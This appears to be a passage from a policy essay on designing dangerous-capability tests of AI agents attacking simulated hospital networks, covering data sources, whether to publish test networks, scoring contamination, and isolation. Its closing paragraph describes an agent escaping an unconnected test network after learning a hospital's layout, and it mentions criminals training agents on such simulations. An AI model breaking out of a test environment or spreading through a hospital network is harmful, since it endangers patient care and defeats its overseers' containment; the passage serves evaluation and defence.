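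The reviews are also few, mostly old and unrepresentative, so they are a poor basis for estimating how likely an attack is to succeed today. They are more useful for showing how hospitals respond, what they forget to prepare and how long recovery takes. Some of this may also have changed, as the HSE's monitoring did after the attack.

Evaluators can handle some of this uncertainty by varying the details they are unsure of. If a model looks about as dangerous whether staff take four hours or two days to respond, the exact delay doesn't matter. If the result changes a lot, health services know which figure to collect. They could supply response times from practice attacks and near misses without publishing full accounts, and those records would be much more recent than the reviews.

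The most serious objection to a realistic simulated hospital is that criminals could practise attacks on it or use it to train an AI agent through thousands of attempts. Liu and colleagues released their networks and testing software publicly, arguing that a lack of open test networks makes it hard to notice new dangers early. A high score on a public test may also come partly from memory, because models may have seen the answers during training. To prevent this, Rodriguez and colleagues used challenges that an outside company keeps private.

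For hospitals, the better compromise is to publish the defender profiles, scoring rules and results, but keep the working test networks and the records of attacks private. This would make the results harder for outsiders to check, so at least one government institute or independent research group should be able to repeat the tests. The test networks should have invented layouts, since a copy of a real hospital's network would expose that hospital's weaknesses.

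Evaluators can also leave out some of the most dangerous material, such as new ways to break in, without losing much realism. In many of the reviewed attacks, criminals started with a valid login, so a test can give the agent one and then measure how fast the agent spreads, whether anyone stops it and how much care the hospital would lose.

The network must have no connection to the internet or to any real hospital, or the test could cause another unintended break-in like those of 2026. An escape would be especially dangerous because the agent would have just learned its way around a simulated hospital.
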